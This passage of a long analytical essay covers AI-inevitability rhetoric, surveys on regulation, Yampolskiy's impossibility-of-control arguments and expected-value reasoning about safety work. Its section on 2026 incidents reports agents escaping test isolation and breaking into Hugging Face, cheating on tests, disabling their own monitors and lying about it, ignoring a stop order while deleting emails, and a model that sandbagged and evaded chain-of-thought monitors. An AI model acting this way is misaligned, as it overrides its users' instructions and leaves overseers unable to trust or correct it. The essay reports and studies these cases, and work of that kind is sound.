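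She also notices that industry witnesses seemed to contradict themselves by presenting AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules would stall it. These claims could both be true if AI is sure to arrive somewhere in the world, but American rules could still determine whether it arrives in the United States first. In that case, though, the senators had a real choice about how much of the country's lead to risk for safety, and calling AI inevitable made that choice harder to see.

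### How companies and campaigners write about the future

Barkett compares two essays from late 2024, "The Intelligence Age" by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and "Machines of Loving Grace" by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He argues that both present the arrival of AI as capable as people as the next stage of history, when it depends on decisions by particular companies and investors. Altman, for instance, sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked", without mentioning the people who chose to fund it.

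That is a fair observation, but other passages fit the argument less well. Altman also wrote that the path to the new age is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", which implies that the new age might not arrive without that will. When Amodei wrote that humanity was heading somewhere, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", he was referring to democracy and the rule of law, which he hoped AI would help to spread. Two years later he was calling for a slower pace. Barkett says that he studied how the essays work as rhetoric and did not test whether they persuade anyone.

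Critics of the industry can sound fatalistic too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on the harm that AI already does to marginalised groups. The paper argues that all three present the future as fixed unless people adopt a particular remedy, which is a global off switch for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and control by the affected communities for DAIR.

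MIRI says that catastrophe is close to certain if governments do not step in, which is a reason for them to step in. *Oldenburg and Papyshev* call this account fatalistic, but a doctor who tells a patient that he will die unless he has an operation isn't a fatalist. Their criticism is stronger against MIRI's choice of a single remedy. A reader who is convinced that only a worldwide halt can work, and who thinks a halt impossible, may well give up on smaller measures that would have helped.

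Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite an earlier study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four countries described AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argued that uncertainty about AI called for leadership and investment, and none concluded that it should do nothing. Once a government has invested, it wants a return, which gives it another reason to continue. In these documents, the belief in inevitability went with a good deal of action, much of it aimed at getting more AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is still unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

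### What surveys can show

Surveys cover far more people than studies of speeches and essays do. They tend to show that people who doubt AI can be controlled care more about rules, which is the opposite of what one might expect if those doubts led to resignation.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. About 70 per cent agreed at least somewhat that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. Using a statistical model of the answers, the researchers estimated that 48 per cent of those who most strongly feared uncontrollable AI thought the European Union's planned AI rules were not strict enough, compared with 17 per cent of those who most strongly rejected the fear. But the fear barely predicted whether people wanted any legal requirements for AI, probably because 90 per cent of respondents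 did. Only 23 per cent had heard of the EU rules before, so many of the opinions about their strictness were probably quick reactions.

A larger survey, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), found a similar pattern. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States chose between pairs of made-up regulatory proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, and the proposals also differed in who would regulate and at what level. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety. The preference was stronger among those who considered AI risky or its effects on society unpredictable.

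The researchers randomly assigned the features of the proposals in the survey, so we can say that putting safety first *caused* more people to choose a proposal. We can't say whether people's opinions of AI affected their choices, because those opinions were not assigned. People who find AI unpredictable may prefer safety for that reason, or a cautious temperament may explain both the opinion and the preference.

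Both surveys also asked about fears that AI will become uncontrollable. Those fears concern system control, whereas inevitability concerns trajectory control. Someone might reasonably think that no one could steer a superintelligence but that governments could still prevent one from being built, and that person would have good reason to want strict rules.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) come closer to the right question in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. Using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, they compared trust in government with support for slowing AI down and for banning its most advanced forms. Their measure of trust combined three answers: whether people trusted governments as part of the AI system, whether they thought governments had the power to regulate AI, and whether they thought governments could enforce the rules effectively.

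Among people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in AI and AI companies, those with more faith in government were more supportive of a slowdown and of bans. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) in faith in government went with an increase of 0.23 standard deviations in support for a slowdown and 0.20 in support for bans. Before the researchers accounted for these other factors, the correlation was −0.05 with support for a slowdown and −0.01 with support for bans, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust the companies tend to oppose a slowdown, which can hide the connection.

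When they used only the first of the three answers, about trust in general, both figures fell to 0.09. Belief that governments have the power to act may therefore account for much of the relationship, which would fit the idea that a sense of futility discourages people. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because combining three answers gives a more reliable measure than using one, and that could explain part of the difference. The cause could also run the other way, if people who want a ban persuade themselves that governments could enforce it.

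In the same survey, people who saw AI as riskier were much more likely to support both a slowdown and bans. One of the four risk questions was whether AI was likely to cause human extinction. So people can be pessimistic about AI's future and still strongly want to do something about it. However, supporting a ban in a survey takes little effort, and these figures don't measure how many people would spend time campaigning for one.

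### Would an experiment settle it?

The best test would randomly assign people to be told either that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does or that governments could still prevent or delay it, then give everyone a chance to sign a petition or donate to a campaign. Such an experiment is hard to find, and perhaps nobody has run one. Bullock and colleagues could not tell from their own data what causes people's views about regulating AI, and they call for experiments to find out.

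Researchers have run experiments on related questions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. So what people read about AI can change which policies they want, though neither account was about whether AI could be stopped.

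*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that people considered a narrower range of futures when an AI system made a prediction, and that a human expert's prediction had an even stronger effect. It made little difference whether the AI was presented as a virtual character, a chatbot or just the label "AI". The paper suggests that the effect depends on how much authority people think a predictor has. If the same is true of predictions about AI, a chief executive who calls AI inevitable may narrow people's sense of what is possible more than an anonymous blogger would. But that is an extrapolation from experiments on a different subject.

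Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Presenting alarming facts about climate change increased people's willingness to share information about it more than any other intervention did, but it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that would get real trees planted. Frightening people may therefore make them talk more and do less. This is only indirect evidence about hopelessness, because the message said that climate change was terrible, not that it was unstoppable.

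### Should people stop calling AI inevitable?

Some critics object to talk of inevitability on grounds that don't depend on experiments. As Google DeepMind's Allan Dafoe summarised their view for 80,000 Hours, people who speak as if advanced AI is bound to come, with certain properties, deprive citizens of the agency to reimagine what it could be. Barkett makes a similar point about the essays by Altman and Amodei. The essays never mention a future in which AI develops more slowly or other institutions lead it, even to argue against it, so readers have no occasion to choose it.

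Dafoe replied that people should save their effort for places where it will last. One of his examples of a strong underlying trend is the recovery of the German and Japanese economies, which returned to roughly their pre-war path within a decade of the devastation of the Second World War. If even a war did not change their course for long, a campaigner might reasonably wonder whether her work will change anything.

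Both sides worry about wasted opportunities. A group that spends ten years demanding a permanent worldwide halt it could never get may miss the chance to win mandatory safety tests. If a group instead decides that nothing can be done, it may never ask for a treaty that governments would have signed. Dafoe's advice helps avoid the first mistake, and the critics are right to warn about the second.

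The case of the ten companies complicates Dafoe's advice, because some facts about what is possible depend on what people believe. The computing power needed to train a model doesn't, but whether a company would join a pause depends partly on whether it thinks its rivals will. An adviser who tells each company that its rivals will never hold back may be describing the situation accurately while helping to keep it that way.

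It doesn't follow that campaigners should spread false hope. Suppose none of the ten companies is holding back, and a campaigner falsely tells each one that the others have agreed to stop. If they all believe her, they all stop and the claim comes true. But if only five believe her, each of them will see just four others holding back. Those five will start building again a year behind their rivals, and they probably won't listen to her next time.

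A conditional pledge avoids this risk. Each company could promise to hold back once seven companies have signed, so none would have to do so with fewer than six others. Until then, signing wouldn't restrict a company at all, so even one that expects the effort to fail could sign. Many treaties similarly take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them. The companies would still need some way to check that the others were keeping their word, but they could sign without first trusting one another.

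## If AI systems could not be controlled, should people build them?

Companies would probably find it easier to sign a conditional pledge if none of them expected to control the system they were giving up. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that they should not expect to control it, because no safe design for superintelligence is possible. If he is right, the obvious advice is not to build it, but people can follow that advice only if they have some say over whether anyone builds it.

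### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy finds a fault in each of the four kinds of control from his self-driving car example: explicit, implicit, aligned and delegated.

He offers a paradox against explicit control, in which the AI obeys literally. If someone orders the AI to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to do as it was told. No AI can therefore follow every order, but this has little bearing on how dangerous AI is. No human employee could follow the order either, and an AI could reply that it makes no sense, much as a calculator shows an error when someone divides by zero. His better objection is that people give foolish and malicious orders, which an AI under explicit control would carry out.

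Under delegated control, the AI decides for itself what is good for people. Yampolskiy considers Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that such an AI should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. He objects that those improved people would not be us and might even conclude that it is wrong to have children. The AI would then have to force their values on us or replace us with people who shared them. This objection is strong if the AI acts on the improved values at once, but weaker if it only makes suggestions that people can refuse. In that case, though, the AI would no longer be in charge.

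Implicit and aligned control lie in between, and Yampolskiy says that each trades some safety for control, or some control for safety, without guaranteeing either. He writes in *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version of his argument published in Daily Philosophy, that humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both". But a trade-off can still leave people with a good deal of each. His longer paper says that a system at the right point between the extremes could be "very beneficial" and carry only limited risk. So the argument from the four kinds of control shows at most that nobody can have both perfect safety and perfect control.

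### The borrowed theorems

Yampolskiy also borrows impossibility results from more than a dozen fields. One comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who pointed out that a regulator which responds only to errors can never be perfect, because if it prevented every error it would have nothing to respond to. A thermostat, for example, acts only once the room has begun to cool, yet it still keeps the room comfortable. So the worry about superintelligence must be that a single error could be too large to correct, and Ashby's result doesn't show that.

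Another such result is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can combine people's rankings of several options into one ranking for society while meeting a few reasonable conditions. An AI may therefore be unable to serve "human values" as a whole, because people's values conflict, though they conflict much less over whether an AI should kill everyone.

The most relevant result is Rice's theorem of 1953. It says that no program can examine every other program and always tell correctly whether it has some property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which in the case of AI safety goes roughly like this:

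1. Suppose somebody has a checker that can tell, for any program, whether it gives an acceptable answer to every question.
2. Take any program X, and ask whether X will ever finish running.
3. Write a new program that first runs X and then, if X finishes, gives acceptable answers to every question. If X never finishes, the new program never answers anything.
4. The checker will approve the new program exactly when X finishes, so it can tell us whether any program will finish.
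5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nothing can do this for every program. So the checker cannot exist.

Some programs can be checked even though no method works for every program. For example, a program that counts to ten and stops will clearly finish. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI in this way, but they argue that people can still build AI systems with proven properties. One method is to start from small components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. Another is to add a judge, a program that examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default, so that the system never produces an output the judge rejects, whatever the model inside it does.

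Melo and colleagues acknowledge two serious difficulties. Somebody has to write the judge, which means stating precisely what people find acceptable. And an agent runs in a loop, so a proof about one output does not cover a long series of them. They would force the system to stop after a fixed number of steps, which makes it possible in principle to check everything it could do. Checking everything may still be hopeless in practice, because even a prompt of 20 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2¹⁶⁰ possible versions, or about 10⁴⁸.

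Yampolskiy considers this reply and quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote that "we would be toast" if we had to control an intelligent machine that had arrived from outer space, but that fortunately we get to design our own. Yampolskiy agrees in theory but doubts that people will design AI for safety in practice. He notes that a leading AI conference might have 10,000 attendees, of whom about 100 go to the safety workshop. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, he estimates, they would have only a 9 per cent chance of building the first general AI, which leaves a 91 per cent chance that nobody will have designed it for safety from the start.

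This treats the first developer as if it were picked at random from the people at a conference. A few companies now lead the field, and they employ safety researchers, so the head count is weak evidence. His worry is still reasonable, because these companies train neural networks rather than assembling their models from proven components. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes the result as mostly an enormous set of numbers that nobody can interpret. Even a very careful company that works this way can't check its system as Melo and colleagues would like.

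### From "no guarantee" to "likely failure"

We also can't infer from Rice's theorem how many AI systems are unsafe. Most bridges, for example, stand for a century, even though nobody can guarantee that a particular bridge will.

Yampolskiy predicts that every safety mechanism will eventually fail in some way. This is more plausible for a system that keeps improving itself, since each new version is another chance for something to go wrong. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says a proof of impossibility would have to show that no AI could modify itself many times with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". Whether this probability stays low depends on how the risk changes from one version to the next. If each version has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of the first 100 does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves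 with each version, the total stays below 2 per cent however many versions follow.

We can't tell from the theorems which of these is closer to the truth, and opinions differ widely. Yampolskiy quotes one writer who put the chance of aligning AI with its operators' goals, in a narrow sense, at about 80 per cent, and another who gave humanity a 1 per cent chance of solving the problem within 20 years.

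Yampolskiy thinks the burden of proof is on those who say control is possible. That seems fair as a rule for deciding what to build, since we expect an aircraft maker to show that a plane is safe before it carries passengers. But the rule is not evidence that control is impossible.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test, and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the dangerous actions. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Some agents recognised that they were probably exceeding their authority and carried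 on, while others refused to take part.

Other developers' agents have also exceeded their authority. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reported that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents from both companies took unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 per cent of thousands of test runs. That figure depends on the tasks the researchers chose, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

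SmarterArticles also reports that in February, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting them. It kept going after she messaged it to stop, and she had to run to her computer.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) covered two more cases, both from October. One agent switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. Another removed its own monitor and then told a programmer that it had not. OpenAI did not yet know whether the agents had followed other instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

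These cases are good evidence that developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will stay within their authorised scope. They don't meet the strict definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the July attack, and the company later paused some of its training.

Safeguards also made a large difference. When OpenAI later tested the same kind of task with the instructions and software that surround its public products, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also found that the monitoring system in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but no such monitor was running at the time. OpenAI was judging its own safeguards after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction would still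 be very valuable, even without a guarantee of safety.

People also failed to use the control they had, and an off switch is of little use if they learn too late that they should have used it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reported that a model spent test cryptocurrency from somebody else's account in June and that OpenAI discovered this only on 25 September.

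### A better-behaved model that is harder to watch

Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks.

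According to the same document, Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on how often the monitor notices misbehaviour as well as how often it occurs. Suppose that Sol misbehaved 10 times and the monitor caught 8 of them, then flagged Astra 4 times. Astra might have misbehaved 5 times if the monitor still caught 80 per cent of cases, or 10 times if it caught only 40 per cent. OpenAI has some reason to believe that Astra misbehaved less, because Astra also did well in other alignment tests and the evasion happened largely when testers asked for it. But a low number of flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the monitor can detect less.

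Later models may be even harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the possibility that other companies would take its new design further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

We can't tell from the incidents whether control will get easier or harder, partly because nobody is sure what caused them. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes a hypothesis from Yoshua Bengio that earlier training had rewarded the agents for cheating whenever the automatic grader missed it. If so, better graders might solve much of the problem. But in another case the article describes, an AI model grading a task did not consistently flag unauthorised behaviour. And if models learn to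 hide cheating as they become more capable, each generation will need a better grader than the last.

### The argument for not building

Many people who doubt that anyone could control superintelligence think nobody should build it. Their argument has three premises:

1. People could not control a superintelligence.
2. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be catastrophic.
3. People can avoid building one.
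4. So they should not build one.

Aguirre accepts all three premises. The first doesn't have to be certain, however. Suppose that a controlled superintelligence would bring a benefit of 1 and an uncontrolled one a loss of 99, and that *p* is the probability of losing control. Building is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 99

which means that *p* must be below 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but someone who accepted them would refuse to build even if control were 95 per cent likely to succeed. An opponent of superintelligence therefore doesn't need Yampolskiy's proof, only a risk that is too large for what is at stake.

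The second premise is open to doubt. Yampolskiy himself writes that losing control doesn't necessarily endanger humanity's existence and only means that "we are not in charge". Aguirre concedes that a superintelligence might treat us well, but objects that the future would then belong to it rather than to us. Many people would consider that a catastrophe even if they lived comfortably. Others might not mind, so part of the disagreement is about values.

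The third premise is about trajectory control, and no evidence about how AI systems behave can establish it. Aguirre defends it by pointing out that very few companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. He argues that governments could therefore limit the computing power developers use, check that they comply, and make them strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. He thinks the main thing missing is political will.

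Suppose a campaign for such limits lowers the probability that anyone builds a superintelligence by 2 percentage points. If building one would lead to catastrophe 10 per cent of the time, the campaign reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 points; at 90 per cent, it reduces the risk by 1.8 points. The campaign is therefore nine times as valuable on the more pessimistic view of control. But if it can't affect what people build, it has no value in either case. Someone who believes that superintelligence is uncontrollable and certain to arrive has no reason to try to prevent it, though she may still have reason to prepare.

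The premises also affect each other. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks a proof that alignment is impossible would make coordination easier, since "no one wants to build an unaligned AI system". But the proof would have to convince nearly everyone. If five companies put the risk of losing control at 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, and each builds only if it thinks the risk is below 10 per cent, then four will hold back, but the one that estimates 5 per cent will build and all five will face the result.

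### A ban, safer systems or a proof

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want an international agreement to stop the race to build it.

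Neither position requires control to be impossible. Yudkowsky once said he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances if it had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing, but he thinks it has neither. The statement's supporters also don't have to decide whether Yampolskiy is right. The ban can end if he is wrong and scientists eventually agree on a safe method. If he is right, the first condition will never be met, and there will be no reason to lift the ban.

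But every country able to build a superintelligence would have to keep to the ban, and past restraint has worked badly where breaches were hard to detect. It is also difficult to say in advance which model would count as superintelligent. Aguirre's limit on computing power is easier to measure, but governments would have to keep lowering it as developers learned to do more with the same chips.

A second response is to continue safety research because partial control is better than none. Yampolskiy supports this despite his conclusion, writing that we can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts". In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt disagrees. He thinks a superintelligence would exploit the smallest gap in any safeguard, so imperfect safeguards merely encourage companies to keep developing AI. Jan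 Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI at the time, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, but some things are "good enough". Yampolskiy told him that research might raise the chance of success from 1 per cent to perhaps 2, though Hunt thought it was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

Hunt has a point if Yampolskiy's figures are right. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, and research cuts the chance of failure from 99 to 98 per cent. If that progress also encourages companies, raising the chance of building to 51 per cent, the overall risk rises slightly, from 49.5 to about 50 per cent. But if research cuts the chance of failure from 40 to 20 per cent, it lowers the overall risk unless it also at least doubles the chance that somebody builds. So the objection is strongest for those who think control is almost hopeless.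 Hunt doesn't show that safety research has encouraged development, although training on human feedback, which safety researchers developed, did make chatbots more useful.

Researchers could also try to find out whether control is possible. Yampolskiy complains that the field has skipped this step, although computer scientists normally check that a problem has a solution before spending years on it. Even a proof of impossibility could be useful. He quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who says that such a proof should make people look carefully at the methods it does not cover. For AI, these might include groups of narrow systems that are each easier to control, which Yampolskiy suggests as an alternative to a single powerful one. However, researchers may never find a proof, or it may depend on a definition of control that many of them reject.

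| Response | If control is possible | If control is impossible | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional ban** | Delays the benefits until people agree on a safe method | Prevents catastrophe for as long as the ban holds | Trajectory control over every capable developer |
| **Safety research** | Makes success more likely | May still reduce harm from weaker systems, but could encourage building | Developers who use the results |
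| **Finding out whether control is possible** | Shows which designs to pursue | Gives every developer a reason to stop | An answer that convinces the optimists in time |

People can pursue all three at once, and each can help the others. A ban would give researchers time, and their results could show whether the ban's first condition holds. Safety research needs the least agreement, since one company can use a better monitor without asking its rivals.

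### When the systems obey

If Yampolskiy is wrong and developers learn to control superintelligence completely, people will still have reasons to act. Hunt thinks that in the near term people are more likely to use advanced AI maliciously than to lose control of it. Aguirre warns that even an AI that reliably did what people wanted could leave a handful of companies, or the governments they merged with, in charge of most of the economy. Yampolskiy sees one consolation if he is right, which is that malicious people could not fully exploit an AI that nobody controls.

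Better control of AI systems therefore makes it more important who gives the orders. A general who wants to overthrow a government today needs thousands of soldiers to obey him, and some may refuse. With AI systems that always obeyed, he might need only the password. Legislators could require several people to approve the most dangerous commands, and give courts or inspectors access to the records. Such rules would be much easier to pass before anyone had that much power.

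## How much influence over the outcome makes effort worthwhile?

A law that stops one general from commanding an army of machines makes a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. So does a monitor that catches more misbehaving agents. Whether partial influence of this kind is worth the effort depends on how much difference it makes, what is at stake, and what else people could do with the same time and money. In symbols, an effort is worthwhile if

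Δp × V > C

Here Δp is the change the effort makes to the probability of the outcome, V is the value at stake, and C is the cost, including the good the same effort would have done elsewhere.

Suppose a research programme reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people by one in a million. The expected number of lives it saves is

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

This is an average over the possibilities. The programme will almost certainly save nobody, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody.

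*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that preventing one young child's death from malaria with bednets costs about $3,710. At that price, saving 8,000 lives would cost about $30 million. If the research programme costs $5 million, it does much more good than bednets. If it costs $1 billion, the same money spent on bednets would save about 270,000 lives, and the programme would have to cut the risk by 34 in a million to match that. The comparison ignores future generations, and no charity could hand out bednets at that price forever, but it shows why a chance of helping isn't enough to make the programme worthwhile.

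The figure of 8,000 doesn't depend on the initial risk. A fall from 50 to 49.9999 per cent saves as many expected lives as a fall from 1 to 0.9999 per cent. But it matters whether people describe a change in percentage points or as a share of the risk, because cutting the risk by a tenth lowers it by 2 points if it was 20 per cent and by only 0.2 points if it was 2 per cent.

Δp includes only the change that would not have happened without the effort, and this is hard to estimate when many people contribute. A similar test applies to work that would make a catastrophe less damaging rather than less likely.

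### When the starting point matters

The level of risk can still affect how much difference a given effort makes. For example, a town may be raising its levee without knowing how high the next flood will be. An extra metre helps only if the water rises above the old levee but not above the new one. If floods usually reach about five metres, adding a metre to a one-metre or ten-metre levee will probably change nothing. The extra metre helps most when the levee is about five metres high. A graph of the town's chance of staying dry against the height of the levee is therefore S-shaped.

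Preventing an AI catastrophe may be similar. Perhaps safety research has to reach a certain standard before superintelligence arrives, and nobody knows how high that standard is. The usual formula for an S-shaped curve is the logistic function

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where p is the probability of success and x is the amount of effort, counted from the point where success and failure are equally likely. The marginal effect, or the slope of the curve, is p(1 − p). The last column below gives the expected lives saved by a small push that raises x by 0.001, with eight billion lives at stake.

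| Chance of success | Marginal effect, p(1 − p) | Expected lives saved by the push |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0.0099 | 79,000 |
| **10%** | 0.09 | 720,000 |
| **50%** | 0.25 | 2,000,000 |
| **90%** | 0.09 | 720,000 |
| **99%** | 0.0099 | 79,000 |

The same push achieves about 25 times as much at even odds as it does when success is nearly hopeless or nearly certain. So people who say it is too late for effort to matter much have a point, as do people who say that everything will probably be fine. But even at a 1 per cent chance of success, the push saves 79,000 expected lives, which would cost nearly $300 million to save with bednets. Someone who accepts those odds has reason to be selective about what she funds, but not to stop funding. The case for funding does eventually fail, since at a one-in-a-million chance of success the push saves about 8 expected lives.

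Other efforts reduce risk in proportion to the work done. If a disastrous accident is equally likely to start at any one of 100 test sites, making one site safe removes a hundredth of the original risk, whether it is the first site or the last. By contrast, if everyone knows a flood will reach exactly five metres, the first four metres of a levee are useless unless somebody builds the fifth, so the levee is worth starting only if the town has a fair chance of finishing it. Nobody has measured which pattern best describes AI risk, and safety research, treaties and security may each follow a different one.

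### Do people who disagree about the risk have to disagree about what to do?

Published estimates of the risk differ widely, partly because they are estimates of different things. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, at one in six, where an existential catastrophe is one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at "over 1 in 3", but he doesn't say there how likely it is to end badly.

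If we take MacAskill's figure as one in three and Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the risk of catastrophe from such an explosion is about 33 per cent. Yampolskiy quotes two writers, the more hopeful of whom gave alignment, in a narrow sense, about an 80 per cent chance of success. If the other 20 per cent meant catastrophe, the risk would be a third of that, or about 7 per cent.

A $1 billion programme that gives the push in the table has to save more than 270,000 expected lives to do more good than bednets. This requires p(1 − p) to be above about 0.034, which is true for any risk between about 3.5 and 96.5 per cent. The programme saves about 500,000 expected lives at a risk of 7 per cent and about 1.8 million at 33 per cent. People with either estimate should therefore fund it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of about five. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent or at 99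 per cent should turn it down.

The size of the push is an assumption, and it matters more than the size of the risk. If the push were a tenth as large, the programme would save at most 200,000 expected lives, even if catastrophe were as likely as not, and nobody should fund it at that price. For a decision like this one, people would often do better to argue less about how likely catastrophe is and more about how much the programme would achieve.

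### Measuring progress in log-odds

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's prospects had become so poor that doubling its chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested measuring progress in log-odds instead. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that the log-odds scale stretches out the probabilities near 0 and 1. An improvement from one chance in a million to two is invisible on an ordinary graph, but on the log-odds scale it is as large as an improvement from 1:1 odds to 2:1, because both double the odds. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling counts as one bit.

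On the logistic curve, the log-odds (with natural logarithms) equal x, so a unit of effort adds the same amount whatever the starting probability. This helps people with very different views compare projects. Suppose an optimist puts humanity's chance of survival at 80 per cent and a pessimist puts it at 1 per cent, and they agree that a new way of detecting deception in models would double the odds. The optimist's estimate rises to about 89 per cent and the pessimist's to about 2 per cent. They can agree that the method is worth one bit, and is better than a method worth half a bit, without settling how much danger humanity is in.

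However, the number of lives a bit of progress can be expected to save depends on how much it changes the probability of survival. The optimist's bit is worth about 710 million expected lives, while the pessimist's is worth about 78 million. Anyone choosing between AI safety and malaria, or deciding when to work hardest, therefore has to convert bits back into probabilities. Yudkowsky seems to accept this. He wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed about 50 per cent likely, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

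A pessimist should also allow for the chance that she is wrong. If she thinks the optimist's estimate has a one in ten chance of being right, the new method raises humanity's chance of survival by about 1.8 percentage points on average, and half of that gain comes from the possibility that the optimist is right. So uncertainty about the danger makes effort look more worthwhile to someone who would otherwise be close to despair.

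Yudkowsky warns against going further and *assuming* the convenient possibility. People tell themselves that everyone is doomed unless some hopeful premise is true, so they may as well plan as if it were, and they seldom do this only once. After four such premises, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has a 1-in-625 chance of being real, and using money and talent that could have gone into something useful.

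He called his attitude "dying with dignity". Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the aim of maximising the log-odds of survival but finds the phrase demotivating. He prefers a metaphor from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand. The two phrases imply much the same actions, so the choice between them is mostly about morale, but demoralised people tend to work less.

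### Tiny chances of enormous gains

If all that matters is probability times value, a large enough prize can justify almost anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a story called "Pascal's Mugging". A man who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you tomorrow with an astronomical reward. You don't believe him, but he can always promise more. Unless you are completely certain that he is lying, some promise will be large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

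Wilkinson gives a moral version. You can spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to save one life, or on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. It has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The general view, which Wilkinson calls *fanaticism*, holds that for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, there is some prize large enough to make the gamble better. He admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but he defends it.

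One of his arguments, which he takes from Nicholas Beckstead, goes like this:

1. Start with one life saved for certain.
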